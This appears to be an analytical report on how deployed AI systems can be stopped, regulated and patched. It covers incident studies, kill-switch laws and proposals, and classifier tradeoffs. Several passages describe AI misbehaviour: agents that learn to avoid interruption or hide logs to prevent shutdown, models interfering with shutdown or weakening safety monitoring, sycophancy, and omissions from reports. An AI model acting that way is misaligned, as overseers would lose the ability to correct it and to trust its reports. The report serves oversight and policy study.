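The two models gave the same answer in 91% of incidents on whether AI was central, in 80% on what stopped the system, and in 60% on feasibility. Some of this agreement is chance, since "no stop" is nearly always a good guess. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 respectively, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than guessing. Kappa tends to look low when most cases fall into one category, but 0.32 is still modest agreement for the answers behind the feasibility findings. Perez gives no agreement figure for the choice between a legal and a technical gap.

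The 80% figure is more robust. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically throughout, 83% had no stop, and resolving the disputed cases the other way raises the overall figure to 86%. The models can still both be wrong when they agree. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which they had agreed, chosen from the harder and more serious ones, and changed the coding of five.

The finding that most gaps are legal is much weaker, because it depends on one coding rule. Perez instructed the models to classify harm from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap. He reasoned that the main things missing were a duty to take such content down and a remedy that works across borders. But he also wrote in the coding instructions that reliably screening such content in advance isn't technically feasible, so a reader could fairly call the gap technical.

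Perez tests the rule by reversing the 78 cases in which it settled a disagreement between the models. Counting these as technical gaps lowers the legal share from 80% to 68%. However, a keyword search of the models' explanations suggests that both also cited the rule on their own in about 249 of the 506 legal cases. Counting those 249 as technical would leave 257 legal gaps and 375 technical ones, which would overturn the finding that most gaps are legal. Excluding them gives a legal share of 67%. Missing authority seems to be common, but these results don't show that it is four times as common as missing technology.

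Changing how incidents are coded can't correct for bias in which incidents the database contains. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) lists reporting bias among the main limitations of research based on reported incidents. If the shop's night shift notices a strange refund and switches off the agent, no journalist will write about it. The database accepts near misses, but one that gets no publicity is unlikely to be added. If companies had quietly stopped another 2,000 malfunctions, the share without a stop would be 30% instead of 80%. Unreported malfunctions that nobody stopped would raise the figure again, and nobody knows how many there are of either kind. The 80% therefore describes publicly reported harm, not the chance that a malfunctioning system will keep running.

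### What organisations are reported to do

A second study, *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), covers what people did after an incident, whether or not they stopped the system. It draws on 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and the AIAAIC repository, with one news article for each. A language model extracted the actions reported in each article and found none in 2,803. It then assigned 6,893 of the remaining entries up to five of 32 response types each. Twenty-three of the types come from an MIT taxonomy of recommended safeguards. Popchanovska and colleagues added the other nine, including lawsuits, compensation and denial, because the taxonomy didn't cover everything that organisations and authorities do.

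| Reported response | Share of classified entries, lowest and highest of the three databases |
|---|---|
| Action by courts, police, regulators or lawmakers | 34–45% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30–43% |
| Incident reporting | 29–42% |
| Restriction of the system or its use | 20–25% |
| Compensation and other financial or commercial measures | 13–16% |
| Denial or refusal to act | 3–4% |

Investigations are thus reported more often than restrictions. This fits Perez's result, though the studies draw partly on the same database and so don't fully confirm each other. The restriction figure is only a rough guide to stops. It includes OpenAI's decision to have ChatGPT remind users to take breaks, but leaves out a publisher's temporary pause on AI-written articles at the news site CNET.

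The labels are fairly consistent. Two people labelled 300 entries without seeing the model's choices, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.76 with each other and 0.84 and 0.88 with the model. Uneven news coverage is a bigger problem. Lawsuits and fines make the news, but a company may retrain its model or adjust a filter without telling anyone. Silence and delay are also rarely reported, so denial is probably undercounted. Popchanovska and colleagues also warn that a reported response may be only an announcement, and that their data can't show whether any response worked.

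*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) used a stricter definition and found only 48 incidents in the AI Incident Database with an official public response from the organisation allegedly responsible. The database's editors began tagging such responses only in 2023, so the true number is higher. The three studies sort incidents differently, so their figures are hard to combine. Sidhu and colleagues argue that comparing incidents on a large scale requires a common taxonomy and reporting system.

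### Why stops fail

Sometimes nobody uses a stop that works. Early on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that riders passed the man for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee pressed the stop button. The man died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders of the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

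Training and a clear rule are not always enough either. Pilots must abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, but they do so in only about 3% of such cases. Staff can also misread the warning. At a DuPont chemical plant in Texas in 2014, operators blamed a series of alarms on a familiar fault, but the cause was a gas leak, which killed four workers. The shop can reduce both risks by telling night staff in writing that they may stop the agent without asking, and by stating in each alert what action to take.

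A stop can also come too late. Perez imagines an agent that sells its owner's investments faster than the owner can read the confirmations. Stopping it protects whatever is left, but reversing the completed trades is slow and costly. Institutions are slower still. Even a quick response can take days, as when aviation regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after its second fatal crash. Gradual harm also delays stops, because if an assistant strays from its task one reasonable-looking step at a time, no single step seems to justify stopping it. A limit on the total can help. The shop could have its agent pause automatically once refunds reach €5,000 in a day, even if every refund looks fine.

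Other stops reach only part of the system. For example, an agent interrupted at one site can continue at another. A stop can also miss copies and derived products. The company Everalbum trained a face-recognition model on users' photographs without proper consent. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered it to delete the model as well as the photographs, because deleting only the photographs would have let the company keep the model. Outsiders can't easily check that a company has deleted a model, and the order relies on Everalbum's sworn statement. Some partial stops are deliberate. In 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after an order from the country's data-protection authority, but people elsewhere could still use it.

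Stopping a system may cause harm, as shutting down the locomotive did at Lac-Mégantic. Perez gives the example of an AI agent that controls a country's energy supply and diverts power from the country's desalination plants to its own computing. Halting the agent doesn't restart the plants, which need days to recover, and people may have no other drinking water in the meantime. Whoever orders the stop would also need to arrange a water supply.

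Finally, a stop may be unjustified, or at least broader than the evidence supports. After the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The government replaced it with another that had the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. It will often be hard to tell afterwards whether stopping an AI system was justified, because a timely stop prevents the harm that would have shown it was needed.

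Making a stop easier to use tends to increase false alarms. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranks, and put up prominent signs only after a rider was strangled. One British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in a single year. A shop that uses an AI agent can accept quite a few false alarms because a pause does little harm, but a hospital that relies on an agent might reasonably set a higher threshold for stopping it.

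### When the system resists

The failures above can all happen with an escalator, a train or an oil rig, but an AI system might also act to prevent its own shutdown. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) showed how this could arise from ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect rewards. In its example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains on half of the robot's trips outside, and a person then shuts it down and brings it in, so it gets no reward. A trip outside is therefore worth only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended. By the same process, a system could learn to disable its off-switch, or to seek interruptions if they increased its reward.

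Whether interruptions distort what a system learns depends on the learning method. Q-learning, a common method, estimates an action's value from the best action that could follow it. Interruptions therefore don't distort what the system learns in the long run, and it comes to behave as if nobody will interrupt it again. Another method, Sarsa, uses the action that actually follows, including one that a person forces on the system, so interruptions can distort what it learns. A simple change to Sarsa fixes this. The proof for Q-learning guarantees good behaviour only eventually, and it assumes that the system can keep trying every action in every situation, which a shop, for example, can't let its agent do.

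Elliott Thornley's result concerns a system that already has preferences and can plan. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) explains that an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if it keeps running will try to prevent its shutdown whenever it can, and one that prefers what follows a shutdown will try to cause it. Suppose the shop's agent cares only about completing refunds. It expects to complete 100 more if it keeps running and none if someone stops it. It puts the chance of a stop at 10%, so on average it expects to complete 90. If hiding a log would halve that chance, the average would rise to 95, so the agent would hide the log even if doing so meant completing three fewer refunds.

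The theorem applies to an agent that has consistent preferences, plans by predicting its own later choices, and doesn't mind tampering with the off-switch in itself. A developer could try to remove the last assumption by training the agent to dislike tampering, but the dislike would have to outweigh anything the agent could gain by tampering. Perez cites a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that no ordinary scale of rewards can guarantee this, so the command to stop would need absolute priority over every other goal.

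Thorstad thinks these arguments show less than people often think, at least about catastrophes. He argues that an agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and that a catastrophe would set back most goals. He compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat what it has found in the street but drops it when told to. Much of the disagreement is about whether training can reliably produce an agent like the dog, whose preferences change when it receives the command. Thorstad adds that the technical solutions proposed so far make agents considerably less useful, so it matters how large the problem is.

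In experiments, some leading models have interfered with their own shutdown even when told to allow it, though the results vary greatly with the model and the wording of the instruction. Such behaviour is very rare in the incident record, where Perez found two possible cases among the 1,213. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers even after its operators first tried to correct it. It is not clear in either case that the system understood it was being stopped and tried to prevent that.

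The database snapshot ends in May 2026, however, before the cases in which OpenAI's agents weakened the company's safety monitoring. That kind of interference may be a more pressing concern for now than agents resisting shutdown, because if an agent disables the alerts, nobody will know to stop it.

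## Who may order an AI system to stop

Most of the stops in Perez's incident data came from institutions, which can stop someone else's system only if the law allows it. The shop may switch off its own agent at any time, but a regulator needs legal authority to make the shop do so or to make the AI company withdraw the model, and few AI laws provide that authority.

### Stop buttons, duties and powers

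A law can require developers to build in a way to stop a system, require companies to suspend its use under certain conditions, or let a public authority order a halt. In the shop's case, the AI company would have to supply a pause control, the shop would have to use it once it had reason to think addresses were leaking, and an authority could order a halt if the shop refused. These measures depend on each other, because a company can't obey an order without a way to stop the system, and it may not use a pause control unless it is required to.

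Perez looked for all three devices in forty instruments that govern AI, including statutes, technical standards and companies' own policies. Seven contain a binding stop requirement of any kind: the EU AI Act, two Korean laws, a Vietnamese law, two sets of Chinese rules and California's AI Transparency Act. Under the Californian act, if a company licenses an AI system and alters it so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-made, the developer must revoke that company's licence within 96 hours. Other licensees can keep using the system.

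The count of seven out of forty somewhat understates what the law covers. Thirteen of the forty are American statutes on companion chatbots that address the same problem, and counting them as one gives seven out of 28. Another nine are technical standards or company commitments, most of which could not legally bind anyone. Perez also leaves out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes. California's vehicle regulator suspended Pony.ai's test permit, and Italy's data-protection authority got ChatGPT blocked there, without any special law on stopping AI. Authorities probably rely heavily on general powers like these at present, but each power covers only its own kind of harm, so they may not apply to an agent that ignores its instructions without breaking a traffic or privacy law.

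### What the laws in force allow

The table sets out the main provisions in the EU and Asia, largely as Perez describes them.

| Provision | Who acts | Trigger | What the stop affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | The people the deployer assigns to oversee a high-risk system, using a stop that the developer must build in | Their own judgement | The running system |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | The deployer, which must suspend use | Reason to consider that a high-risk system presents a risk | The deployer's own use |
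| EU AI Act, Articles 79 to 83 | National market surveillance authorities | A risk, a breach of the Act or missing formalities, depending on the article | The system's availability on the market, and through recall its use |
| EU AI Act, Article 93(1)(c) | The European Commission | When necessary and appropriate | The availability of a general-purpose model |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60 | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | The running system |
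| Korea, Framework Act on AI, Article 40 | The Minister of Science and ICT | A finding that a company has breached its safety duties | The violation, which can mean ending the service |
| Vietnam, Law on AI, Article 12 | Developers and providers must act; state agencies may order them to | A serious incident | The running system and its availability |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | The provider must act; regulators may suspend the service | Illegal content; for regulators, a refusal to correct it or serious circumstances | Output or the service |
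| China, measures on human-like AI (2026) | The provider must act; regulators may stop the service | A major security threat; for a regulator's order to stop, a refusal to correct | The service |

No authority may use the EU's stop button, the best known of these provisions, or order anyone else to use it. Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that human overseers can bring them to a halt in a safe state. Developers must also describe the oversight measures in the technical documentation and the instructions for use.

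Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act requires a deployer to suspend its use of a system if it has reason to think the system may present a risk, and to inform the developer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. Each deployer decides for itself whether it has such a reason. If one hospital suspends a diagnostic system, the article does not require other hospitals to do the same until they have their own reason.

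Authorities act through Articles 79 to 83 of the Act, which follow the pattern of product-safety law. Under Article 79, if a system presents a risk and breaks the Act's rules, the authority gives the company a deadline to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the company does not comply, the authority must act itself. Article 80 covers systems that a developer has wrongly classed as not high-risk. Under Article 81, if the Commission finds that one country's measure against a non-compliant system is justified, every member state must restrict that system. Article 82 lets an authority demand action against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. Article 83 covers missing formalities such as the CE safety mark.

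These powers can affect a system already in use because the Act's definition of a recall includes disabling it. But they are slow, since the deadline under Article 79 can be as long as 15 working days, or three weeks. An agent that takes 150 actions an hour would take 75,600 in that time.

Article 93(1)(c) is the only binding provision in Perez's survey that applies to the general-purpose model underneath other products. The Commission can require the model's developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it and, if the developer refuses, can impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce this provision since August 2026, whereas Articles 14 and 26 belong to the high-risk rules that start in December 2027. Articles 82 and 83 formally apply already but can have little effect until then.

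The EU's stop-button requirement and duty to suspend will not apply to the shop's agent because it is not a high-risk system. The Commission could in principle order the AI company to restrict its model, but it is very unlikely to do so over a few hundred addresses.

The Act can also shift responsibility away from the company best able to stop a system. Suppose a recruitment agency puts its own name on a CV-screening tool that a software firm built and still runs. Under Article 25, the agency becomes the tool's legal provider and takes on the provider's duties. The software firm must cooperate and give the agency technical access, but mainly to help it show that the tool complies with the Act. The agency's contract should therefore give it the right to have the tool stopped immediately.

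Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibility most clearly between companies and the state. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authority. State agencies can also order a suspension or recall without waiting for the company to fail in its duty. Systems already running when the law took effect have 12 or 18 months to comply, but the authority can act before then if it finds that they risk causing serious harm.

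Korea's older law comes closest to an emergency power, since it covers imminent harm and the recipient of a request must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the head of any central agency can send the request to a developer, a provider, a user or another agency, so in an emergency each agency could reasonably assume that another was handling it. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets one minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation.

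Chinese regulators can suspend a generative AI service, but Perez notes that the rules serve mainly to control information. Suspension normally comes after warnings, public criticism and an order to correct the problem. Under the 2026 measures on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, a provider that stops its service over a security threat must also store the relevant records. No other law in the survey requires anyone to preserve evidence after a stop.

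None of these laws covers the servers, chips or power supply that an agent runs on, or provides for stopping it in several places at once. An authority that used one of them against a widely distributed agent would have to work out whom to call, and in what order.

### The American proposals

No American law on AI lets an official halt a running system because it is dangerous. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report critical incidents but not to halt their systems. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that the president and AI executives signed in September 2026, recommends controls and audits but does not mention halting a system. When the government wanted to restrict two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, it used export controls.

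In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of very large models to be able "to promptly enact a full shutdown" of training, of the model and of every derivative they controlled. Developers would also have had to state in advance when they would shut a model down, and to consider whether doing so might disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill gave no official the power to order a shutdown. OpenAI, Meta and Google were among its opponents, and *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (Jackson, 2025) reports complaints about "technically infeasible requirements". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

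The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, would add the public power. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. It covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have 90 days to issue rules under which these companies must be able to:

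- stop the model from producing output
- cut off its users
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use
- shut the system down

Companies would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days. The Secretary of Homeland Security would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before determining that one has occurred. The Secretary of Homeland Security could then order the company to take any of these measures, in proportion to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied, which DHS would then verify. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day.

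The bill defines four kinds of covered incident. One is unintended conduct by the system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The other three require no harm. They are interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and a "loss-of-control scenario". *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes that scenario as a risky action that the developer did not intend. The bill's wording is broader and includes any case in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, risky or not. If the shop's agent opened strangers' accounts unprompted to close refund cases faster, that might qualify. The main safeguard against overreaction is that the order must be proportionate.

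The bill is otherwise narrow, excluding incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and covering only systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face intrusion, which prompted the bill, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. DHS could argue that the test exclusion stopped applying once the agents escaped, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill would still not cover an unreleased model unless DHS widened the definitions, which the bill lets it do each year.

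In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If Congress doesn't, he would have to reintroduce it, though he would then be the fourth-ranking member of the new Democratic majority.

California is again considering emergency shutdown requirements for AI. In September 2026, Newsom issued an executive order on AI oversight and appointed four experts to advise on it. The proposals then under consideration included requiring companies to develop an emergency shutoff, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026). The recommendations of 18 November go further and would let the state itself order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and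 Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026).

This power would apply when a company refuses to contain its own system, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Developers of large systems would also have to demonstrate that they can shut them down, and to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The demonstration may be the most useful part, because the federal bill provides for verification only after an order, and a regulator that first tests a shutdown during an emergency may find that it doesn't work.

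The recommendations have no legal force yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law". Congress could complicate this with the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill that, as introduced, would stop states from adding obligations in areas such as audits and incident reporting. According to a later summary from one of its sponsors, the bill would preserve stricter state laws, but Broadband Breakfast found no revised text matching that summary.

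### What developers promise about running models

Developers' safety frameworks mostly concern whether to train or release a model. Perez read the current versions and found little about models already in use.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to delaying development and deployment in some circumstances, depending partly on what its competitors do. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company responds to unacceptable risk before release, by withholding deployment. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to halt development of a model that reaches the "Critical" capability level until the company has specified strong enough safeguards.

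An episode in August 2026 suggests how OpenAI treats that commitment. The company could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused internal activities with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model to isolated test environments, but it kept developing the model.

Microsoft's 2022 Responsible AI Standard requires developers to make sure that the people overseeing a system can understand when and how to interrupt it. Developers must also describe how to return to an earlier version and turn features off, and how long each change takes to reach all users. If evidence shows that a system is unfit for one of its purposes, Microsoft must fix it, discontinue it or stop advertising that use while it corrects the problem. The standard assumes that a means of stopping the system exists and doesn't require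 anyone to build one.

Developers that signed the EU's Code of Practice promise somewhat more. Each developer decides for itself whether its model's systemic risks are acceptable, and unless it determines that they are, it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary.

Developers may still stop a dangerous model. Decisions by private organisations were the largest group of stops in Perez's data. But the shop can't learn from these documents what would lead the AI company to withdraw its model, or how much notice the shop would get.

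### How likely must harm be before someone stops the system?

Whoever holds the power to stop a system needs a rule for using it. A simple one compares the cost of stopping with the harm that the stop would avert. Let *p* be the probability of serious harm if the system keeps running, *H* the harm that a stop would avert, and *C* the cost of stopping. Stopping is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, or in other words when:

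*p* > *C* / *H*

Suppose withdrawing a model would cause an outage costing $20 million but could avert $2 billion of harm. Someone should stop the model if the chance of that harm is higher than 1%, which is $20 million divided by $2 billion.

An authority that acts exactly at the threshold will be right to stop the model each time, even though in 99 cases out of 100 no disaster would have happened. A hundred such stops cost $2 billion and avert one harm of $2 billion. The authority will seem wrong nearly every time to the public and to the companies that lose money.

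The threshold also depends heavily on estimates that people will dispute in an emergency.

| Assumption | Cost of stopping | Harm averted | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original estimate | $20 million | $2 billion | 1% |
| Customers' losses add $80 million | $100 million | $2 billion | 5% |
| Attackers can use another model, so a stop averts only a tenth of the harm | $20 million | $200 million | 10% |
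| Both of the above | $100 million | $200 million | 50% |
| The harm could be five times as large | $20 million | $10 billion | 0.2% |

A developer can estimate within hours how much revenue it would lose by stopping a model, but it may not know which hospitals or banks depend on that model through other companies. The harm a stop would prevent is even harder to estimate, because it depends on what attackers or agents would do next and on whether the stop would reach every copy.

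The probability is likely the hardest thing to establish. Suppose the developer's engineers think an alert has a familiar cause and put the risk at 0.1%, while government analysts with secret intelligence put it at 5%. If the threshold is 1%, the decision depends on whose estimate is used. Past cases rarely settle the disagreement. A hundred comparable alerts that all proved harmless would not rule out a 1% risk, and a new kind of failure has no such history.

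Waiting brings better evidence but allows more harm. A brief pause is often a good compromise because it is less disruptive than a full withdrawal and gives investigators time to improve the estimates. Officials can then apply the rule again every few hours to the drawbacks and benefits of continuing the pause.

Most of the legal triggers described above don't follow this rule. Vietnam's agencies generally wait for a serious incident, and DHS would have to wait for a covered one. A 1% risk of a $2 billion disaster would not be enough for either, though a small incident can warn of a larger one. The EU's duty to suspend applies once there is "reason to consider" that a system presents a risk, so it could allow a much earlier stop. But it doesn't mention the harm a suspension can do, and a deployer that suspends a hospital system at every doubt could do more damage than the fault would.

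### Whether governments should hold the power

The best argument for giving a public authority the power to stop an AI system is that the developer has a conflict of interest. Suppose the developer would bear the whole $20 million cost of an outage but only $100 million of the $2 billion in harm, because the rest would fall on strangers. Under the threshold rule, the company would benefit from stopping the model only if the probability of harm were above 20%, rather than the 1% that applies when all the harm is counted. Between those two probabilities, the company is better off keeping the model running even though stopping it would be better for the public. Liability law can narrow that gap by making the company pay for more of the harm, but only if victims can prove their case and the company can afford to pay.

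A law can also settle in advance who may order a shutdown. Congressman Ted Lieu argues in *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) that the government needs "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit that supports the bill, tells Computer Weekly that "no law guarantees" that the companies can shut down their most powerful models. Without a law, officials have to look for another legal basis while the danger continues. When Anthropic objected to the June 2026 directive, it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process "grounded in technical facts".

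Supporters' argument that a public power would also be fast is less convincing. A company can stop its own model within minutes of deciding to. DHS might not hear of an incident for 15 days, and the Secretary would then have to consult two other officials. California's 48-hour reporting deadline would help, but a government order will usually be too slow to be the first response. It is more useful as a backstop when a company refuses to act, which is how California's recommendations present it.

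One objection is that officials will make mistakes. They see less of the system than its developer does, and their incentives may be no better. An official who fails to prevent a disaster may lose their job, while an unnecessary outage harms other people. That lowers the official's threshold for ordering a shutdown, possibly to far below 1%. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises a related concern about the businesses that depend on a model. H.R. 9917 directs DHS to consider disruption to critical infrastructure, but only when it writes the rules on shutdown capability. The clause on emergency orders requires them to be proportionate to the incident but does not mention what else they might disrupt.

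A power this broad is also open to political misuse. Models pursue unintended goals quite often, at least in small ways, so an administration in dispute with a company could probably find a loss-of-control scenario to cite. The Secretary would have to report the reasons to Congress, but the bill does not require DHS to publish its evidence, and it exempts companies' non-public submissions from freedom-of-information laws. The proportionality requirement would limit the power effectively only if someone independent could enforce it quickly.

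The bill's provisions for review are weak on this point. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary then has five days to answer. Silence counts as a refusal, and the order stays in force throughout. The company can also ask a federal appeals court to review the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to decide. The shop and other customers have no right to petition the Secretary.

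A company that used its full 48 hours could therefore wait a week for the department's answer. If the outage in the example costs $20 million a day, a wrongful order costs $140 million over that week, and the threshold for a stop that long rises from 1% to 7%. Faster review would make it reasonable to stop a system on weaker evidence, so people who want a strong emergency power also have reason to want a quick appeal.

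In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) write that it remains "dangerously unclear" who can order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it is justified. H.R. 9917 improves on Korea's law by naming one decision-maker. It is also fairly clear about what the developer can turn off, though not about servers or agents that other companies run. It is weakest in defining when a stop is justified. Public alarm may push legislators to act before they settle these questions. Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted to pause its development.

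The British government has rejected calls for a kill switch. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports the government's argument that superintelligent systems created in the United States would still overwhelm the country. This is a reasonable objection to a British halt on AI development, since developers elsewhere would carry on. It is much less persuasive against a power to stop a faulty system in use. If an agent in a British hospital starts to change prescriptions, the government can order the hospital to stop using it, wherever the model runs. An agent that attacks Britain from foreign servers would be harder to stop, because Britain would depend on another government's power to do so.

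A narrower power would meet many of these objections. The authority could order a stop for, say, 72 hours after stating the probability and estimated extent of the harm, and would need a judge's approval to extend it. It would have to publish its reasons afterwards, leaving out details that would help an attacker. A mistaken order would then lapse after three days, and a company's political opponents would have to persuade a court to keep its model offline longer. H.R. 9917 sets no expiry date for an order and does not specify what a company must repair or prove before it can switch the model back on.

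## How a model in use is patched and returned to service

Taking the agent offline stopped the shop from leaking addresses, but the agent is still faulty, and someone has to change it before it goes back on the website. The fastest changes mostly leave the flaw in the model and make it harder to trigger. Changing the model itself takes days or months and can introduce new faults, so companies often make a quick patch first and change the model later.

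### Six kinds of patch

The times in the table are rough estimates for a company that has prepared, and they leave out thorough testing.

| Patch | Who can make it | Time to take effect | What it reaches | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed instructions | The deployer, or the developer in its own products | Minutes to hours | New conversations in one product | The model ignores them, or a new wording gets round them |
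| New or retrained classifier | The developer, or the deployer for its own product | Hours to weeks | All traffic that passes through it | Attackers find requests it doesn't recognise, and it blocks harmless ones |
| Reduced permissions | The deployer | Minutes | One product | Somebody restores the permission later because the product needs it |
| Rollback | The developer, or a deployer that can still choose the old version | Hours to about a day | Everyone who moves back | The old version has flaws of its own |
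| Further training | The developer, or anyone with the weights | Days to weeks | Everyone who adopts the new version | The behaviour returns in unusual situations, or other behaviour changes |
| Full retraining | The developer | Months | Everyone who adopts the new model | The new model learns the same flaw if nobody has found its cause |

The most durable quick patch for the shop's leak is to restrict what the agent's database login can access, because no prompt can bypass that limit. An instruction never to reveal another customer's address is weaker, because the model receives both the instruction and the attacker's message as text and may follow either.

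Instructions can fix some problems that permissions can't, such as an agent leaving things out of its reports. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests, the two new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduced these omissions. A company that runs the same models in its own agent presumably has to write similar instructions itself.

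OpenAI combined two kinds of patch in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and by Sunday was sure something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. Free users got the old version first and paying users later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

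The rollback also discarded improvements OpenAI had wanted, such as fresher data, and it did not change the training methods that had caused the problem. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change those methods too.

To roll back a model, a company needs a good earlier version to restore. ETSI, one of Europe's official standards bodies, recommends in its standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) that deployers make sure they can restore a "known good state". An old version may still have flaws that the developer has since patched, so the company also needs a list of those patches and a way to reapply them.

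Full retraining is too slow to be a first response. It makes most sense when the flaw comes from the training data, such as when an attacker has planted harmful examples on a public website. ETSI requires developers to document where they got public training data, and the record should include at least the source and the date. If somebody later reports that a source was poisoned, the developer can check whether it trained its model on that source.

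Some research aims to improve the fast patches. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng and colleagues took one example of each known jailbreaking strategy, had a language model write many variations on it, and trained a filter on the results. The filter cut the success rate of attacks by a factor of more than 240 for similar attacks and more than 15 for less similar ones. A developer could therefore respond to a single good report without waiting for hundreds of examples, but an attacker could still remove much of the protection by trying something unfamiliar.

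### What a classifier misses and what it blocks

Classifiers are attractive because a developer can add one without changing the model. On a popular service, however, even a small error rate produces many errors.

**Illustration 1.** A developer adds a classifier to a service that receives 100 million requests a day. One request in 100,000 is harmful. The classifier detects 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones.

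| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Received in a day | 1,000 | 99,999,000 |
| Blocked | 950 | about 500,000 |
| Let through | 50 | about 99.5 million |

Only about one blocked request in 530 is harmful. A patch that wrongly blocks a nurse asking about a drug overdose also does some harm. The estimate of 50 missed requests may be too low, because attackers who find a wording that gets through will keep using it and share it.

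The developer can reduce false alarms by sending only the flagged requests to a slower, more accurate classifier. If this second check confirms 95% of the harmful requests it receives and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones, wrongly blocked requests fall from 500,000 to about 5,000, while missed harmful requests roughly double, from 50 to about 98. This tradeoff is worthwhile for minor harms such as rude poems, but perhaps not when a missed request could help someone build a biological weapon.

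Published systems have lower false-alarm rates than the illustration. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports that its filters raised refusals of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 380,000 per 100 million requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-stage design like the one above and reports a refusal rate of 0.05%, or 50,000 per 100 million requests. A service can also make each false alarm less disruptive by sending the request to a less capable model instead of refusing it.

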